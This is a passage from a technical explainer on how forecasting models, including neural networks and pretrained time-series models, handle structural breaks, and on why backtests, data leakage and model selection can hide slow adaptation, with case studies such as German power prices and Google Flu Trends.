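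Older automatic methods can have the same problem. Taylor and Letham forecast the number of events created on Facebook each day and found that automatically selected ARIMA models, a standard family of statistical forecasters, were prone to large trend errors when the trend had changed shortly before the forecast started.

### Inputs outside the training range

Suppose a network is trained only on the climb in the running example. If the climb continued past 100, the input windows would soon contain higher values than any in training. After the turn, the values are ones that had appeared in training, since the series passed through 97, 98 and 99 on the way up. But no training window contained them in falling order, and a check on the range of individual values would not detect this.

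What a network does with unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its design. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined feedforward networks with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. It proved that as all the inputs are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the output approaches a straight-line function of that factor. The proof covers two-layer networks trained on squared error, in the theoretical limit of infinitely wide layers and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly linear soon after the inputs left the training range.

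These networks roughly continue trends if their only input is the date, because later dates are larger inputs, and the network eventually extends a straight line into the future. The theorem establishes only that the line's slope depends on the training data and the direction, so the slope may not be the latest one. With frozen weights, such a network would stay on its line after a break, since new observations never enter its input.

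For a network that receives a window of values, the theorem describes what happens when the whole window is scaled up, not when a trend continues. Doubling every value in a window that runs from 5 to 100 gives one that runs from 10 to 200, so the slope doubles along with the level. The next windows of the climb have higher levels but the same slope. Even a forecast that is linear in the inputs continues a line correctly only if its coefficients meet the level and slope conditions from the previous section, and the theorem does not guarantee either.

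Xu and colleagues also proved that, under the same theoretical conditions, a network learns a linear rule everywhere as the amount of data grows, provided that the training inputs cover every direction. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were small when the data met this condition, and much larger when one input was constant or some inputs had only one sign. The windows from the climb fall far short of this condition because they all have a slope of +1 and differ only in level, so the network can't learn from them how the continuation depends on the slope. Many rules would fit the training data perfectly, including "add 24 to the last value" and "add 24 times the slope in the window". After the turn, the first rule keeps forecasting a rise, while the second eventually forecasts the fall.

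Tree ensembles, another common type of forecaster, behave differently. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each, usually the average of the training outcomes there. Beyond the outermost dividing line, the prediction no longer changes, and the same holds for an ensemble that adds or averages many trees. When a series climbs past its training range, the forecasts of a tree ensemble fitted to raw values therefore level off and underestimate growth. If the modeller trains the ensemble on step-to-step changes and adds its predicted changes to the last observation, it can continue a climb, but it can also continue one that has ended.

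*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that the outputs of deep networks often level off towards a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction that can be made without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average training outcome. A forecaster that worked with raw values and behaved this way would predict that a series at a record high will fall back towards its old average, so it would continue the trend too little.

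Many modern networks also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, in infinitely wide networks, one such step keeps the output within fixed limits however large the input becomes. Xu and colleagues' result does not apply to these networks, because an output with fixed limits cannot follow a straight line forever.

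How a network continues a trend depends largely on whether it receives raw values. If the modeller subtracts each window's mean and divides by its spread, then reverses both steps on the forecast, every window of a steady, noiseless climb gives the network the same input, however high the series rises. The network can then continue the climb without leaving its training range. But a falling window still falls after rescaling, so a network trained only on climbs has no example of how to continue it.

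## How pretrained forecasting models behave after a break

*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that a pretrained forecasting model can adapt to a new regime even though its weights are fixed, because it conditions each forecast on the observed history. *CLOUDADV* (2026), which uses such models to choose the size of virtual machines, concludes that they have "no fitted parameters to become stale" and need no retraining when workloads change. *Position* (2026), which calls universal forecasting models a category error, argues instead that models that see only the history confidently project obsolete patterns into the new regime.

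A pretrained model forecasts a series using weights learned from other series, where breaks may have been rarer or of a different kind. These weights determine how the model combines old and new observations in its input window. The speed of recovery after a break depends on how close this learned rule is to the best possible one.

### Averaging over the possible break dates

When the date of a break is unknown, the best rule under squared error is a weighted average. The forecaster considers every date k at which the break might have happened. For each date, it fits the new regime's rule only to the observations after k and makes a forecast mₖ. The final forecast is

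Σ (αₖ × mₖ), with αₖ proportional to πₖ × p(data | k).

Here πₖ is the prior probability of a break at date k, and p(data | k) is the probability of the observed data if the break happened then. The weights αₖ add up to 1, and one of the candidates can be "no break so far". Statisticians call the method Bayesian model averaging. It is optimal only if the true process is among the candidates.

The running example shows how quickly such an average can change direction. Suppose the average covers three candidates: no break, a break at step 0 (the true date) and a break at step 2. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the forecaster is given both slopes and a noise standard deviation of 5, and that the readings fall exactly on the true line.

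| Candidate | Prior | Weight at step 4 | Forecast for step 28 | Weight at step 8 | Forecast for step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 0.90 | 0.55 | 128 | 0.000001 | 132 |
| Break at step 0 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 72 | 0.91 | 68 |
| Break at step 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 76 | 0.09 | 72 |
| Weighted average | | | 103 | | 68 |

Four steps after the turn, the average forecast is still 31 units too high. After eight steps, it is almost exactly right, because the data have practically ruled out an unbroken climb. A linear forecaster can't adjust this way because its weights are fixed. In practice the new slope is also unknown, so each candidate has to estimate it from the few observations after its break date, and recovery takes longer.

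Dudley and colleagues show how a transformer can approximate this average in a single pass. Fitting a linear rule takes only a few totals, such as the sum of each input times its output. In their construction, an attention head, the part of a transformer that averages over earlier positions, computes running averages of these products. The next layer multiplies these averages by the number of positions to get running totals, so the network has to receive the position as an input.

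Other attention heads then look up the totals at each candidate date. Subtracting the total up to date k from the latest total leaves only the data after k, which removes the old regime from that candidate's fit. The remaining layers calculate a forecast and a weight for each candidate, and add up the weighted forecasts. The lookup takes one head per candidate date, so one head is enough if the network receives the exact date, and a range of 11 possible dates takes 11. The proof covers only one break and linear rules.

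### Transformers trained on sequences with breaks

Dudley and colleagues tested whether training produces such behaviour by running the regression experiment described earlier with four levels of information about the break: none, the range of possible dates, the exact date from the start, or the exact date only after the break. In training, the break came anywhere between the tenth and twentieth of the 30 examples.

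Before the break, the version that was given the exact date of the break from the start had the lowest error. The other three had to allow for a break at any moment, which made their forecasts more cautious and less accurate. At the break, the error of the version with the date rose to roughly that of a forecast made without any data on the new rule. The other three were still applying the old rule, and their errors reached almost ten times that baseline.

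The version that received the break date afterwards caught up after one step. The two versions without an exact date needed several more observations, and their errors followed almost the same path. This similarity is expected because every training break fell in the same range, so even the version given no information could learn that range from its training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how such a network performs when a break occurs at a time not covered in training.

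The researchers repeated the test on artificial dynamical systems in which each state depends linearly on the previous one. Each sequence had 40 states, with the break after the seventeenth, and the researchers again averaged the errors over 5,000 sequences. The version without a date first extrapolated the old dynamics, then recovered over several steps. Its errors stayed close to those of a Bayesian forecaster with the same information, even though consecutive observations were now dependent.

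In a variant of the regression task, the new rule was approximately the old one with its signs reversed, so the old data still helped predict the new rule. The transformer that was given the exact date of the break matched a Bayesian forecaster that used this relationship. Similarly, a network trained on many trends that reverse at the same speed could forecast a fall of 1 per step in the running example almost as soon as it detected the turn.

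Because these networks had met a break in every training sequence, a model pretrained on ordinary series may not adapt as well.

Dudley and colleagues also ran a test on real data, using an existing model pretrained to predict from tables. They cut Thai infectious-disease records from 1980 to 2021 into episodes of 30 observations, each around a known policy change. The model received all but one episode as examples and forecast the next three values from every point in the held-out episode. All versions had a marker for the expected direction of the policy's effect, and some also had the distance to the policy date.

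Supplying the date of the policy change reduced the mean absolute error by about 25 percent at the worst forecast origins, which came shortly before the change, where a three-step forecast reaches across it. The gain therefore came from advance warning, and it shrank once the model could infer the new regime from recent observations. Supplying the distance in time to Federal Reserve announcements similarly reduced the error of next-day forecasts for the federal funds rate and the S&P 500 share index. Supplying dates helps with scheduled events but not with unannounced breaks.

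### Alternating slopes

Two widely downloaded forecasting models did much worse on a pattern of repeated breaks. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) tested Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5 on six kinds of artificial series. Each model received 200 values and forecast the next 200. The researchers changed one property of the series at a time, kept the noise the same, and checked whether that property also changed in the forecast. They used 50 noise sequences for each setting.

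One kind of series repeated the turn in the running example at regular intervals. It rose by 1 per step for a fixed number of steps, called the dwell time, then fell by 1 per step for the same number, and kept alternating. Both models reproduced the pattern at short dwell times but failed abruptly at longer ones. The counts of visible turns in the table follow from the dwell times and the 200-step window.

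| Steps between turns | Turns visible in the input window | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | Pattern preserved | Pattern preserved |
| 10 | 19 | Pattern preserved | Pattern preserved |
| 25 | 7 | Pattern preserved | Failure |
| 50 | 3 | Failure | Failure |
| 75 | 2 | Failure | Failure |
| 100 | 1 | Failure | Failure |

We can learn little about the models from the failure at 100 steps. The window contains one climb and one fall, so no forecaster could be sure that another turn was due. TimesFM-2.5's failure at 25 steps is more serious, because the window shows seven evenly spaced turns and the noise is tiny compared with the slopes.

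Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a longer dwell time from the effect of fewer visible turns. Their results for smooth waves suggest that the number of repetitions is not the whole explanation. Both models preserved a sine wave with a wavelength of 100 steps, which repeats only twice in the window, but failed on the alternating series with a dwell time of 50, which also repeats every 100 steps.

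The two models also made different errors. At dwell times of 50 or more, forecasts from TimesFM-2.5 tended to turn too rarely, so they continued a trend for too long. Forecasts from Chronos-2 tended to have turns too close together, which does not resemble extrapolating an old trend.

One possible cause is uncertainty about when the next turn will come. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with jumps between 0 and 1, all the models forecast a fixed pattern of jumps well. As the jumps became more random, though, the forecasts from TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt (another Amazon model) moved towards the middle of that range. Averaging over several possible turning dates would flatten alternating slopes in the same way.

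Jander and colleagues instead suspect the training data, because trends and cycles seem to dominate it. No one has directly tested either explanation on the alternating series. TimesFM's synthetic training data included trends made of straight segments, so training on some broken trends was evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

The researchers also conclude that both models overestimate persistence, meaning how strongly each value resembles the one before. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because even the best forecast would be smoother than the data. In one experiment, each value was a fraction β of the previous one plus new noise. The best forecast h steps ahead is then βʰ times the last value, which fades smoothly to zero. Both models produced nearly flat forecasts, much as they should have, but a flat line has a higher measured persistence than the jagged series it continues.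 The same problem affects the experiment on long-lasting trends, where both models smoothed out the jagged series. The smoothness of these forecasts therefore doesn't show that the models are slow to respond to a break.

### Slopes that are too shallow

In other measurements, by contrast, models continue trends too little. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, generated artificial series from a trend, a seasonal cycle and noise. He divided the slope of each 24-step forecast by the slope of the true, noiseless continuation. A ratio of 1 means the forecast has the right slope, and 0 means it is flat.

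| Method | Linear trend | Damped trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| ETS (exponential smoothing) | 1.02 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| Theta | 0.66 | 1.16 | 0.67 |

The small Chronos model forecast only four-fifths of the slope of a linear trend and about a third of the slope of an exponential one. Methods without pretraining can also underestimate slopes. Theta, a simple statistical method that won a large forecasting competition in 2000, flattened the linear trend even more than Chronos did.

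Forecasting a shallow slope can help when trends are weak. Cherif also compared the methods on 36 real series, using the mean absolute scaled error. In the half with weaker trends, Chronos-Bolt-small averaged 0.98 and exponential smoothing 1.67. In the half with stronger trends, they averaged 1.39 and 1.64, and that difference was not statistically significant. These results are consistent with the idea that the model forecasts more accurately when it doesn't extend slopes that won't last, but the two halves may also differ in other ways.

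The slope experiment used only a small model, and none of its artificial trends broke. The ratio is undefined when the true slope is zero, yet Cherif reports a value of 0.51 for series with no trend. The seasonal cycle may have given those series a slope over the 24 steps, but if so, it could also have affected the other ratios. A damped trend is nearly flat by the end, so small errors in slope can change the ratio a lot.

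Larger models may behave differently. Cherif expects the effect to persist in them but did not test this. In experiments by Jander and colleagues, Chronos-2 largely preserved the slow drift of a random series, while TimesFM-2.5 underestimated both upward and downward drift. That need not be a fault, because a cautious forecast is sensible when the evidence is weak. The drift was at most 0.05 per step and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so an estimate from 200 steps would have a typical error of about 0.07, larger than the drift itself.

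These results don't contradict the failures on alternating slopes, because a model can make every slope too shallow and still be late to reverse it. Suppose a forecaster starts from the last observation and extends 80 percent of the least-squares slope of the window. In the running example, it would behave as follows at lead 24:

| Steps after the turn | Miss with the full slope | Miss with 80 percent of the slope |
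|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 43 |
| 24 | 40.5 | 37 |
| 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 96 | 0 | 5 |

Flattening the slope reduces the error just after the turn, but the forecast still points upwards until step 48, as it does without flattening. Once the window contains only data from after the turn, the flattening makes the forecast fall too slowly. A ratio measured on unbroken trends therefore does not show how long a model takes to change direction.

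A newer model, TimesFM-3, which Google released at the end of August 2026, seems to cope well with a jump in level. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared it with classical methods on nine artificial processes. One process jumped by ten times the standard deviation of its noise, 70 percent of the way through the input window. The windows held between 24 and 200 observations, so between about 7 and 60 came from the new level.

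Over 12-step horizons, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for every combination of process and window length, including those with jumps. Each classical method's error reached at least 2.2 times the best for some combination, although the largest of these errors occurred on short seasonal series. The result is encouraging, but a jump in level is the easier kind of break, and the jump tested here was too large to mistake for noise.

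At longer horizons, Ebrahim and colleagues found an error almost opposite to extrapolating an old trend. One of their processes grew quickly and then levelled off. Three pretrained models, including TimesFM-3, all predicted a decline 25 to 48 steps ahead, while the actual level stayed flat. A model that extended the earlier growth would have forecast too high.

### When a shorter history helps

*t0* (2026), the report on a new pretrained model, describes a case where a longer history made forecasts worse. On a dataset of COVID deaths, the model scored 22 percent better with only the last 64 observations than with the full history of 182, which included the early months of the pandemic. The score was the continuous ranked probability score, which assesses a forecast's whole range of probabilities. A model that discounted obsolete data perfectly would not forecast worse with more history, so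 this one evidently gave the early observations too much influence or used them in the wrong way.

Shortening every input window would be a poor remedy. In the same tests, cutting the history to 64 observations made forecasts 42 percent worse for hourly series and 3.7 percent worse for daily or less frequent series. A window of that length covers fewer than three daily cycles in an hourly series but nine weekly cycles in a daily one.

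*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy for TimesFM-3, whose average error on benchmark datasets with long series rose by 31.8 percent when it received only the last 512 observations. Long histories help these models on average, even though they can make forecasts worse after a break. A user who suspects a break can forecast once from the full history and once from the recent part, but the difference between the forecasts doesn't show which is right.

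### Economic shocks

In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested three families of pretrained models through the COVID-19 pandemic. Using all the data since 1999, each model forecast the annual growth of New Zealand's GDP and three of its sectors one quarter ahead. The table shows the mean absolute errors for services, in percentage points. The persistence forecast repeats the last growth rate.

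| Model | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 to third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.33 | 5.11 | 0.89 |
| ARIMA | 0.27 | 5.00 | 1.24 |
| TimeGPT-1 | 0.38 | 4.4 | 2.16 |
| Moirai (base) | 0.11 | 1.65 | 0.65 |

The errors of all four rose sharply during the pandemic. Nixtla's TimeGPT-1 had been only slightly worse than persistence before the shock, but its error was more than twice as large afterwards. The three Chronos models did about as well as persistence in the last period, with errors of 0.87 to 0.89. Salesforce's Moirai remained the most accurate, though its error was about six times its pre-pandemic level. Part of that increase may reflect a more volatile economy rather than slow adaptation.

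According to the paper's abstract, pretrained models regain their accuracy faster than classical ones. But according to its discussion section, their forecasts overshoot once the shock subsides, lag more than those of other models, and stay biased for several quarters. The statistical tests are inconclusive. In the last period, which has only seven quarters, no pretrained model was significantly more accurate than persistence for GDP or any sector.

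Moirai's low error during the pandemic also needs explaining, since past growth rates could not have been used to predict a lockdown. Annual growth rates measured one quarter apart have three quarters in common, so some of the later swings were predictable. But Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen these series in pretraining, which the next section covers.

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided most of this problem by testing on data from 101 macroeconomic series recorded after the models' documented training data ended. On these data, TimesFM-3's performance was not significantly different from that of the classical methods. The comparison was not limited to periods after a shock, so it can't show which type of model recovers faster.

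The size of a shock may also be a poor predictor of how much forecasts worsen. On traffic data, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (*Severe but Harmless*, 2026) found that frozen pretrained models performed up to 29 percent worse in the regime with the mildest change by standard measures.

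## Why held-out and walk-forward tests can miss the problem

Modellers normally score a forecaster on data kept out of training before they deploy it. If those data contain few or no breaks, a model that adapts slowly can score as well as one that adapts quickly, or better.

### The two tests, step by step

Suppose the modeller has 1,000 observations and wants to test the network from the running example, which has 96 inputs and 24 leads. For a held-out test, the modeller splits the observations by date, for example using the first 700 for training, the next 100 for validation and the last 200 for the final test. The modeller trains several versions of the network on the first 700, picks the one with the lowest error on the validation observations, and scores only that version on the last 200.

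In the strictest form of the test, which Hewamalage and colleagues call fixed-origin evaluation, every forecast starts from the same point, just before the test block. With networks, modellers more often slide the input window through the block, which gives 177 forecasts, starting from observations 800 through 976. They then average the errors over all the forecasts and all 24 leads, and report a single number.

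A walk-forward test also moves the origin, and the modeller can refit the network along the way. With steps of 24, the modeller fits the network to the first 800 observations, forecasts observations 801 to 824 and records the errors. The modeller then moves the origin to observation 824, refits the network with the 24 new observations and forecasts again. The last of the eight forecasts starts from observation 968, when the number of training pairs has grown from 681 to 849.

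Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that refitting is optional. To avoid retraining, a modeller can train the network once and move only the input window. The test is then the same as a held-out test with a sliding window.

Refitting also makes it easier to leak information from the future, because the test data at one origin become training data at the next. For example, if the modeller standardises the whole record in advance, using the mean and spread of all 1,000 observations, even the first forecast depends on values that come after it. (Tests of methods that update deployed models can leak future outcomes in a similar way, which a later section covers.)

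### A test block without a break

Held-out and walk-forward tests measure accuracy only under the conditions in the test block. If a record has one break, equally likely to fall anywhere, a test block covering the last fifth has a 20 percent chance of containing it.

Suppose the turn in the running example comes at observation 500. All the test windows then fall within the descent, so the network only has to continue an unbroken fall. Its score doesn't measure how well it would have forecast at observations 501 to 596, when its window held values from both regimes.

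If the data end before the trend turns, the series rises in every test window. The rules "add 24 to the last value" and "add 24 times the slope in the window" then both score perfectly. Their forecasts differ only after the trend turns, when the network is already in use.

A turn at observation 900 does fall inside the test block. Of the 177 forecasts, 77 end before the turn. Another 24 start at or before the turn and reach past it, so nobody could have got them fully right. The other 76 start after the turn, and only their errors depend on how quickly the network adapts. A single average error mixes all three groups. The last forecast starts 20 steps before the final pre-turn value would have left the window, so the test doesn't include the end of the recovery.

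### How an average dilutes a break

Even when a test contains breaks, the calm periods between them can decide the result. Consider two models. Model A has an average error of 1.0 in calm periods and 10 for the 48 origins after each break. Model B has an error of 1.1 in calm periods and 3 after a break. If there is one break every N origins, their average errors are

A: 1 + 9 × 48 / N

B: 1.1 + 1.9 × 48 / N.

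| Origins per break | Model A | Model B | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 1.19 | B |
| 3,408 | 1.13 | 1.13 | Tie |
| 5,000 | 1.09 | 1.12 | A |

With hourly forecasts, the two models tie when a break occurs about every 20 weeks. If breaks are rarer, model A scores better on the test, even though its errors after a break are more than three times as large as the other model's.

That may be the right result. Over 5,000 origins with one break, model A's errors add up to 5,432 and model B's to about 5,591. Model B's errors total 336 less after the break, but they are slightly larger the rest of the time, which adds about 495. If breaks will be as common in the future as they were in the test, and the harm from an error is proportional to its size, the average is the right criterion and the user should choose model A, because its better forecasts in calm periods outweigh its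 slow adaptation.

The choice of error measure also affects which model scores better. Suppose every individual error has the size given above, but the modeller averages squared errors instead of absolute ones. An error after a break then counts as 100 for model A and 9 for model B, and model B has the lower average error unless breaks are rarer than one in about 20,800 origins. A grid operator that can absorb small errors cheaply but has to buy emergency power after large ones might therefore prefer model B even at break rates where the mean absolute error favours model A.

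### The number of regimes is the sample size

The harder problem is finding out how common breaks are. Suppose there is one break every 2,000 origins on average. Model B is then the better choice in the long run, with an average error of 1.15 compared with 1.22 for model A. But if breaks occur independently, a test block of 2,000 origins has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and on such a block model A has the lower error, 1.0 compared with 1.1.

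| Origins in the test | Breaks expected | Breaks needed for B to win | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 2 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 6 | 7% |

(These figures ignore breaks that fall close together or near the edge of the block.)

The modeller therefore needs 20,000 hourly forecasts, or more than two years of test data, to reduce the risk of choosing the wrong model to 7 percent. Although the test includes thousands of forecasts, it contains only about ten independent events for this purpose. Forecasting every 15 minutes instead of every hour would quadruple the number of origins over the same dates but add no breaks.

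Adding more series helps only if they break at different times. Sales records from a hundred shops in one city may contain a hundred drops in March 2020, but the same pandemic caused all of them. According to Meyer and colleagues, evaluations of pretrained models typically cover many series but split each one at a single date, so they test variety across series more than change over time.

Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, notes that public leaderboards combine many datasets and domains into one score, which can hide wide differences in accuracy on the kind of series a business forecasts. Benchmarks also rarely report how well models handle structural breaks. He advises organisations to run walk-forward tests on their own data instead. These tests are relevant to the organisation's series, but three years of sales data may contain only one or two breaks.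 Older data would add more breaks, although one from fifteen years ago may not resemble the next.

### What refitting does to the score

A walk-forward test that refits the model at every forecast origin measures the accuracy of the model together with its retraining schedule. If the owner then deploys the model with frozen weights, the test score doesn't measure the accuracy of the deployed system.

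In the running example, the first training pair taken entirely from the descent has a window covering steps 1 to 96 and a target covering steps 97 to 120. From step 120 onwards, a network refitted at every origin can learn from such pairs how a falling window continues. A frozen network trained only on climbs has no such pairs in its training data.

The effect on average error can be large. Suppose model A recovers from a break only when someone retrains it, and ignore the time needed to collect data on the new regime. If the test retrains the model every 96 origins, a break at a random moment causes 48 bad origins on average, as in the example above. If the owner retrains it only every 2,000 origins in use, or about every 12 weeks with hourly data, a break causes 1,000 bad origins on average. With one break per 5,000 origins, model A's average error is 1.09 in the test and 2.8 in use.

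Conversely, a test with frozen weights would make model A look worse than it is if the owner plans to retrain it every day. The test should therefore follow the planned retraining schedule, including any delay before new data arrive and before a retrained model goes into service.

### Test periods that a pretrained model has already seen

A held-out test works only if the model has learned nothing about the test data. When training a network on one record, the modeller can ensure this by using only data from before a cutoff date. But the developers of a pretrained model choose its training series, which may include the test period and any break in it. The model could then forecast what followed the break using what it learned from that data, without adapting to the change.

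Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published models and identified 401 datasets, only 6 percent of which had never been used to train any of the models. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was also used to test Chronos and TimesFM on supposedly new series. Overlaps are hard to find because the same data is renamed, rescaled and resampled across collections, and one electricity dataset appears under three names.

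Even a small overlap between pretraining and test data may matter. Meyer and colleagues summarise an experiment in which the developers of GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark, compared two versions of Salesforce's Moirai. One was trained on none of the test data, and the other was pretrained on 0.1 percent of it. The version with the overlap had an average percentage error 8 percentage points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones. Its advantage was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest.

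These numbers are uncertain. The version with the overlap came from an earlier publication, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. The summary also lists some results from one dataset under another dataset at a different horizon, which looks like a copying error.

A model can also learn about a break from other series that went through it. To test this, Meyer and colleagues trained small transformers to forecast the S&P 500 stock index through the crash of early 2020. They used two training sets, each with 484 series that included seven other stock indices but not the S&P 500. The stock data ended in December 2019 in one set and continued through 2020 in the other, so a model trained on the second set could learn the shape of the crash from markets in Frankfurt, London or Tokyo.

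Up to the start of May 2020, the version trained on data that included the crash elsewhere had a mean absolute error of about 190 index points, compared with about 217 for the other. It did better in eight of ten runs from different random starting points. For the rest of the year, the two versions were equally accurate on average. The advantage during the crash was only about 12 percent, and all ten runs used the same crash, but that advantage came from seven of 484 series.

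The benefit was much larger in an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, which Meyer and colleagues also describe. A model trained on bus, road and train traffic forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with 43 percent less error when its training data covered the test period. Almost all the training series were closely related to the metro series, so this benefit is close to the largest that such a leak could produce.

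Nobody knows how large these effects are in commercial pretrained models. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have shown significant effects of direct overlap only in isolated cases, and that the effect of related series is largely unknown. Still, a pretrained model's low error in 2020 is weak evidence that it adapts quickly, and this applies to Moirai's results on New Zealand's economy in the previous section.

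Meyer and colleagues propose scoring models only on data from after the latest date in any compared model's training set, which would prevent both kinds of leak. But if the newest model is four months old, the test can cover only four months, which may not include a break. A leak-free test with many breaks is therefore hard to build unless the modeller creates the breaks artificially, as the next section describes.

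### Choosing the best of many models

Modellers rarely test just one model. They may try several architectures with different window lengths and settings, and keep whichever has the lowest error. The winning score is then partly luck, because it is the lowest of many noisy scores. Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, puts the size of this luck at roughly

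σ × √(2 × ln M / T),

where M is the number of candidates, T is the number of independent test cases and σ is the typical variation between cases. With 96 candidates and 2,000 independent cases, this comes to about 0.07σ. But errors in the same regime tend to be similar. If the test block contains four regimes and the errors vary mainly between regimes, T is closer to 4, and the luck could be as large as 1.5σ. (The real figure would be lower, because similar models make similar errors.)

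Selection can also favour relations that held only during the test period. Suppose the true outcome is the sum of two inputs plus noise, and each input has a variance of 1. A model mistakenly gives them weights of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1. Its mean squared error is then higher than the true model's by

0.5 × (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. With a correlation of 0.95, the mistake adds only 0.025, because the excess weight on one input almost makes up for the missing weight on the other. If a break changes the correlation to −0.75, the same mistake adds 0.875, which is 35 times as much.

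The two models could be hard to distinguish before the break, even with a long test. The wrong model would need only a little luck, or a temporary pattern that it happens to fit, to come out ahead. Testing more candidates increases the chance that at least one of them has such an advantage.

Xue tested this on artificial data in which several components moved together at first and then stopped doing so. He trained 96 configurations of four types of network, including DLinear and two transformers, and ranked them by their error on a validation block from before the change. This ranking barely predicted their accuracy afterwards. The rank correlation between errors before and after the change was 0.077, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

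The model with the lowest validation error had a mean squared error of 0.0375 before the change and 0.633 after it. A transformer with a slightly higher validation error of 0.0446 had an error of only 0.262 after the change.

Choosing by validation error was still better than choosing at random. After the change, a randomly picked configuration had an average error of 0.760, compared with 0.606 for the configuration with the lowest validation error among 16 candidates and 0.633 for the one with the lowest among all 96. Validation helped weed out poor models, but searching beyond 16 candidates brought no further benefit.

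### German power prices

Xue ran the same comparison on hourly German electricity prices from 2012 to 2017. Prices depend largely on net load, which is the demand left for other power stations after subtracting wind and solar output. In the early years, a model could do well by relying on the price 24 hours earlier. The correlation between prices a day apart was 0.703 in the validation data, but it fell to 0.511 as wind and solar output grew. The correlation between daily changes in price and daily changes in net load stayed between 0.76 and 0.81 throughout.

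A network that relied on yesterday's price had therefore learned a relation that later weakened, although the same data contained a more durable one. For the configuration with the lowest validation error, the error rose from 0.284 before the change to 0.399 afterwards. This increase of about 40 percent is much smaller than the one on artificial data. The validation results were also more informative here, since they distinguished the networks that received data on demand and renewable output from those that received only prices.

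Xue's preferred model has the relation between price and net load built in and adds a learned correction based on recent patterns. It shrinks this correction when the current inputs look unlike the training data. In a separate experiment, he compared this model with the transformer PatchTST and with whichever of 120 forecasting rules had the lowest validation error. The table shows the mean squared errors before and after the change.

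| Method | Artificial data, before | Artificial data, after | German prices, before | German prices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.044 | 0.283 | 0.298 | 0.417 |
| Best of 120 rules | 0.020 | 0.611 | 0.116 | 0.210 |
| Preferred model without the check | 0.018 | 0.330 | 0.142 | 0.424 |
| Preferred model with the check | 0.022 | 0.095 | 0.141 | 0.178 |

On the artificial data, the rule with the best validation score failed badly after the change. But on German prices, the rule chosen the same way came close to the preferred model and had about half the error of PatchTST. So selection by backtest can work reasonably well, at least when the candidates include rules that use the right variables.

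The comparison also favours the preferred model, because Xue gave it the correct structure. He knew that structure because he designed the artificial data himself and the role of net load in power markets is well known. A modeller who doesn't know which relation will last can't build it in. Even with this structure, the preferred model without the check did no better than PatchTST on German prices after the change.

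This single-author preprint covers one artificial process and one change in a real market. The results from the artificial process show that a backtest can be almost useless as a guide to accuracy after a break, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

The choice of test data can also affect which model ranks first. Meyer and colleagues cite a study by Roque and colleagues in which 46 percent of the models could have appeared best on a favourable choice of four datasets.

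### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends passed a held-out test and then failed in use. It was a linear regression, not a neural network. It used the volume of certain web searches to estimate the current share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness, rather than to forecast future shares. Google launched it in November 2008, and its estimates appeared one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

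To build Google Flu Trends, the developers compared 50 million common search queries with official flu figures and kept the 45 that gave the best fit. They had 128 weeks of data from each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points, but these covered only four flu seasons. Many other things also peak in winter, and the 100 best-matching queries included searches about high-school basketball, which the developers left out.

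The held-out test covered 42 later weeks in each region. The average correlation between the estimates and the official figures was 0.97, higher than in the data used for fitting. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study by researchers at Google and the CDC, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) explain that all the data used to build and test the model came from ordinary seasonal flu. The test therefore could not cover any other kind of flu outbreak.

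In spring 2009, a new strain of H1N1 flu began to spread outside the usual flu season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Google's estimates captured only 3 percent of the nationwide rise in flu-like illness above its normal level during the first wave.

One reason, according to Cook and colleagues, was that people searched less than expected for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Such queries had made up almost half of the search volume in the model. This is a case of concept shift, because the relation between searches and illness had changed. The unusual time of year may also have affected how people searched.

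The same study contains a real example of dilution. During the first wave, the correlation between the model's estimates and the official figures was only 0.29. Over the whole pandemic period, from March to December 2009, it was 0.91, slightly higher than before the pandemic. The second wave was much larger than the first, so it dominated the calculation and obscured the model's poor performance in the first wave.

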